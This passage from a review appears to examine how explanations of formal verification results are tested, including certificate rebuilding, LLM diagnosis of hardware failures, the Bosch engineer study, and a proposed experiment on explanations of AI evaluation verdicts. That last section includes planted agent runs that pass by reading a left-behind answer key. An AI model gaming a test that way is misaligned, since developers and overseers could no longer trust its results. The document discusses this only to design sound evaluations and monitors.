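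The method was tested on 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures, with 207 named states such as SanctionsScreening. For comparison, four language models wrote and read explanations in all 16 possible pairings.

| Source of the explanations | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Trained network, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Best pair of language models | 76.1% |
| Trained network, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
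| The templates that the network learned from | 96.4% |

The paper's main comparison is 90.0% for the network against 76.1% for the language models. The network produced up to 37 versions of an explanation and, for some types of certificate, kept the one whose rebuilt certificate covered the most of the original, while the language models had one attempt each. With a single setting, the network did worse than all 16 pairs.

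Rodriguez and colleagues defend the comparison on grounds of speed and cost. The network produces all 37 versions in 185 milliseconds, while 37 calls to a language model would take about six minutes and cost $0.74. Speed and cost are good reasons for a bank to choose the network, but they don't show that it writes more faithfully. The language models, which included GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also now out of date.

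Some of the language models' errors were harmless too. One explanation failed because it contained "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure", which would hardly mislead a reader. Having a program insert the names would prevent such errors. Others were more serious, such as leaving states out of a long list or assigning a state to the wrong part of a proof.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer. It shows that the 48 templates the network learned from do better than the network on the same check, so anyone who has a template for a certificate is better off using it. A trained network would be more valuable for certificates without templates, but the experiment didn't test any. All the certificates came from one field, and new state names would require retraining. When Rodriguez and colleagues held back one template of each type during training and tested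 on it, the pass rate fell to 82.4%.

### False claims that survive the check

The network that rebuilds the certificates can make mistakes. It fails 3.6% of the templates' explanations, so Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on the true rate. The network might also rebuild the right certificate from a vague or incorrect explanation. They argue that keeping the two networks separate makes this less likely, but choosing among 37 versions gives this error more chances to happen.

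To test whether the two networks had developed a private code that people can't read, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the explanations before the second network received them. Shuffling the words cut the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two state names cut it to 17.1%, so the second network depends on the words and their order. This is good evidence against a private code, although Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have adapted to each other in subtler ways.

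A more serious problem is that the check can't detect a claim about something the certificate doesn't record. One certificate in the paper, for an unreachable target, lists a single state, TermsNegotiation. Its explanation adds that the execution "explores nearby states without finding a path to the target state". The certificate doesn't record any such search, but the rebuilt certificate can still match the original perfectly.

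The same would happen if a language model explained P2's failure by adding that the receiver was unready "because its buffer was full". The trace has no variable for a buffer, so the claim would disappear when the trace was rebuilt, and soundness would be 1. A made-up reason would probably waste more of an engineer's time than any other kind of error. Rebuilding therefore works best for checking names, values and steps, and reasons need a different test.

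### Checking the reason for a hardware failure

Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, check reasons against answers that people wrote in advance. They took eight failing traces from four hardware designs and recorded the step at which each property failed, the signals responsible and the mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then explained each failure. An explanation counted as faithful only if it met all four criteria:

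| Criterion | Original prompt, 8 traces | Improved prompt, 6 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 4 | 6 |
| Correct signals | 8 | 6 |
| Correct mechanism | 5 | 6 |
| No unsupported signals | 8 | 6 |
| All four | 3 | 6 |

The model never named a nonexistent signal, so checking only the names would have found no errors. Its mistakes were about when and how the failure happened. In long traces, it sometimes gave the step where the signals first went wrong instead of the later step where the property failed.

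The improved prompt includes the failing step and describes each type of mechanism more clearly. Supplying the step is sensible because the verification tool already identifies it, but the first criterion then mostly tests copying. The other two traces needed hints written specifically for them, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues claim only that the improved prompt works on at least six of the eight. The success rate on new failures could well be lower, because they used the errors on these same traces to improve the prompt.

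Another way to test a diagnosis is to act on it. Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues (2025), in *FVDebug*, present a debugging tool from the chip company NVIDIA that proposes repairs as well as explanations. It works in four stages:

1. Starting from the failed property, it repeatedly queries the model checker for the signals that caused each value, and joins the answers into a graph.
2. A language model examines each value in the graph and has to argue both for and against its being suspicious.
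3. The model follows the suspicious values through the graph and develops several competing explanations.
4. It proposes changes to the design.

The second stage includes a forced argument because a model that only compares a signal with its rule tends to report no problem, even if the rule itself is wrong.

Bai and colleagues tried FVDebug on 38 hardware failures with known repairs. A language model scored the explanations by comparing them with the known causes. To test the repairs, the researchers applied them and ran the model checker again. All three methods in the table used the same language model, o3-mini:

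| Method | Score of best explanation | Repaired at first attempt | Repaired within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the raw trace | 0.783 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Language model with the trace in time order | 0.474 | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| FVDebug | 0.956 | 71.1% | 86.8% |

FVDebug came first on every measure, but at the first attempt it led to only four more repairs out of 38 than the raw trace did. Most surprisingly, putting the trace in time order (the middle row) led to more successful repairs even though the judge rated the explanations much worse. The judge's score is evidently a poor guide to whether a diagnosis leads to a repair.

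A successful repair doesn't show that the explanation was true either. One of the paper's examples is an accumulator, a circuit that adds up its inputs. Its faulty rule turned the signal ready_add on if valid_out was on or valid_in was off. FVDebug's report includes the claim that the rule prevented the circuit from triggering because valid_in was off at cycle 3. This is backwards, because under that rule an off valid_in turns ready_add on. The replacement rule recommended in the report was still correct, but an engineer who relied on that part of the explanation would misunderstand the circuit.

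A repair can also make the property pass vacuously, so anyone who scores explanations by repairs should look for a witness after each one.

Bai and colleagues also tested the tool on two failures from NVIDIA's own designs, each with more than 550,000 lines of code. It took four to six minutes on each failure, and an expert judged that both diagnoses matched the real cause well. Both faults were in the test set-up, not the circuit. One was a counter that missed some inputs, and the other was a missing assumption about an input. The tool didn't attribute either failure to the design, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

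### The Bosch survey

The best-documented test with working engineers comes from the car supplier Bosch. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers and then ran an experiment with 13 of them.

The engineers use formal verification to check how a system's requirements are divided among its components. A model checker tests whether the components' specifications together guarantee the specification of the whole system. If they don't, the specifications are inconsistent, and someone has to find out which ones and why.

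Most of the engineers found this hard:

- Finding the inconsistent specifications was hard to some degree for 30 of the 41.
- Understanding the inconsistency was hard for 30 of the 39 who gave an opinion.
- Formal notation was hard for 18 and easy for 14. Even among the 11 who rated themselves as experts, five found it hard and three found it easy.

Model checking was nevertheless the most common method, used by 18 of the engineers, and 34 thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real projects. These figures don't represent engineers in general, because the researchers used mailing lists and personal referrals to recruit people with some knowledge of formal methods.

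### The before-and-after experiment

The 13 engineers first worked on an airbag system in which a signal from any of four sensors should set off the airbag. They used the model checker's raw output, with the inconsistent specification highlighted. Up to 15 days later, they watched a video about the researchers' explanation tool, then used the tool's output to work on an electronic power steering system. This output identified the inconsistent specifications in near-ordinary English, marked the faulty step in the trace, and gave the value the variable should have had there.

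Each time, the engineers had to identify the inconsistent components and specifications, give the reason, propose a fix and describe the correct behaviour. These are the numbers who succeeded, out of 13:

| Task | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Identified both components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
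| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Described the correct behaviour | 4 | 7 |

(For the reason and the fix, the paper counts only engineers who had identified at least some of the inconsistent specifications.)

They also gave their opinions:

| Opinion | Agreed about the raw output | Agreed about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It helps with understanding the inconsistencies | 9 | 13 |
| It saves time | 6 | 13 |
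| It gives confidence in that understanding | 6 | 13 |

Only four of the 13 would use the tool in their own projects, while five were negative and four had no opinion. Most of the five said it didn't fit their current tools and processes.

### How far the Bosch results go

Both sets of results favour the explanations, even though the experiment put them at a disadvantage in two ways. Seven engineers called the steering system difficult, while two said the same of the airbag. The highlighting also made the raw output easier to read than it normally is.

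The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Nobody worked on the steering system with the raw output, so the improvement may be partly due to practice or to differences between the two sets of questions. Kaleeswaran and colleagues chose this design because they thought it unrealistic to find 30 to 40 suitable engineers within one company. But they could have partly solved the problem with the same 13 engineers by giving half of them the explanation for the airbag and the raw output for the steering system, and the other half the reverse.

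With so few people, chance could also explain some of the differences. In the most favourable case for the explanation, the four engineers who identified all the inconsistent specifications the first time did so again, and the five others improved. If the explanation made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵), and any other pattern would be more likely to arise by chance. The rise in correct reasons is less likely to be due to chance, but it could still come from the change of system.

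Some tasks were also easier with the explanation because it named the inconsistent components and specifications, so the engineers could copy them. Asking why they are inconsistent and how to fix them is a better test of understanding.

Kaleeswaran and colleagues designed their study mainly to collect engineers' opinions rather than to test correct diagnosis, and they registered that plan in advance, which is good practice. The result on speed is therefore based on engineers' opinions about saving time, since the study didn't report measured times. The tasks served partly to screen out people who hadn't made an effort.

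The wording of the opinion questions also changed. Engineers first rated whether the output made them confident, and later whether the explanation made them *more* confident, so the two results, six out of 13 and 13 out of 13, are answers to different questions.

All 13 engineers agreed that the explanation made them more confident that they understood the inconsistencies, including the two who didn't give the correct reason and the four who didn't propose a correct fix. An explanation that raises confidence more than accuracy could do harm, so a test needs to measure both.

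### Studies that measured performance

A safety engineer in the Bosch survey warned about temporal logic formulas: "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean". In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how common such misunderstandings are. Two of them had heard a roboticist give an introduction to temporal logic containing a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

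They ran four rounds of questions over two years, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. There were three types of question:

- Translate a formula into English.
- Translate an English sentence into a formula.
- Decide whether a given trace satisfies a formula.

People made errors on all three, most often when translating English into formulas. The researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods or verification, made errors similar to the students'. Many explanations display the property as a formula, and if the reader misunderstands it, the rest of the explanation won't help much.

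The questions about traces are also a good model for testing explanations, because a program can work out the correct answers, so nobody has to grade written ones. After reading an explanation of P2's failure, an engineer could predict whether the check would have passed if the receiver had been ready at step 2 (yes), or if a second request had arrived at step 1 (no). An engineer who understands the failure should get both right.

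Other studies concern Alloy, a tool that takes a description of a system and searches for examples and counterexamples. *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) points out that unsat cores, minimal examples and similar outputs have elegant mathematical foundations but had not been rigorously evaluated with users. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, which reports a series of crowd-sourced experiments, found that minimal counterexamples helped people reason about specifications in some cases and hindered them in others. This finding is a reason for caution about assuming that a shorter trace is better, as most methods of counterexample analysis do.

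*Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) tested two other choices: how many examples to show at once, and whether to include negative examples, which break the rules. Negative examples helped in certain settings, but the effect of showing several examples was less clear. For P2, a designer could show the failing run beside one in which the acknowledgement arrives just in time.

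### A test for explanations of AI verdicts

The Bosch engineers saw only correct verdicts with correct explanations. Developers who rely on AI evaluations and monitors have to deal with wrong verdicts too, and a persuasive explanation might make those harder to notice. A test could therefore include both:

1. Prepare 16 agent runs with known causes, four of each type: genuine failures, good runs that fail because the testers broke the grader, earned passes, and passes that the agent got by reading an answer key the testers had left within reach.
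2. Generate an explanation for each verdict with the tool under test, and leave its mistakes in. Check each explanation for faithfulness, but don't tell the participants the result.
3. Give 20 developers all 16 verdicts and logs. Each developer gets explanations for half of them, two of each type. Vary the half so that every verdict appears equally often with and without its explanation.
4. For each verdict, have the developer choose an action (change the AI system, change the task, repair the grader or test set-up, or accept the result) and state how confident they are, from 0 to 100%.

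The main score would be the share of correct actions. The testers would also record the time taken and the rate of misplaced confidence, which could be the share of all decisions that were wrong but made with at least 80% confidence.

This design gives 160 decisions with explanations and 160 without. About 150 of each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct, at the usual 5% significance level. But this calculation assumes that all the decisions are independent, and decisions by the same developer are not, so 20 developers is a minimum.

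The testers should report true and false verdicts separately, because an average can hide a serious problem. Here is an invented result:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action on true verdicts | 70% | 90% |
| Correct action on false verdicts | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

The explanations make developers more inclined to believe the verdict, whether or not it is right, but the average doesn't show this. The overall effect depends on how often the verdicts are wrong. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 are false in normal use. With explanations, developers would make 95 mistakes on true verdicts instead of 285, and 30 on false verdicts instead of 20. The explanations would be worth having unless a mistake on a false verdict did more than 19 times as much harm as one on a true verdict, which it might for a monitor that guards against rare but disastrous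 actions.

The faithfulness check from the second step helps identify what to fix. If developers go wrong mainly after unfaithful explanations, the tool needs to produce more accurate ones. If they go wrong after faithful ones, the problem is more likely to be the presentation, or perhaps a missing fact. A third group of verdicts could come with text that is as long as a real explanation but only repeats the verdict. If this text raises developers' confidence as much as the real explanations do, the extra confidence has little to do with what the explanations say.

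Once a tool is in regular use, its owners can also record how often developers change something after a warning. This rate is easy to collect and reflects real work, but it can mislead, because developers may fix harmless problems to make the warnings go away or be right to ignore false alarms. To find out how often either happens, somebody has to review a random sample of both the warnings that developers acted on and the ones they dismissed.
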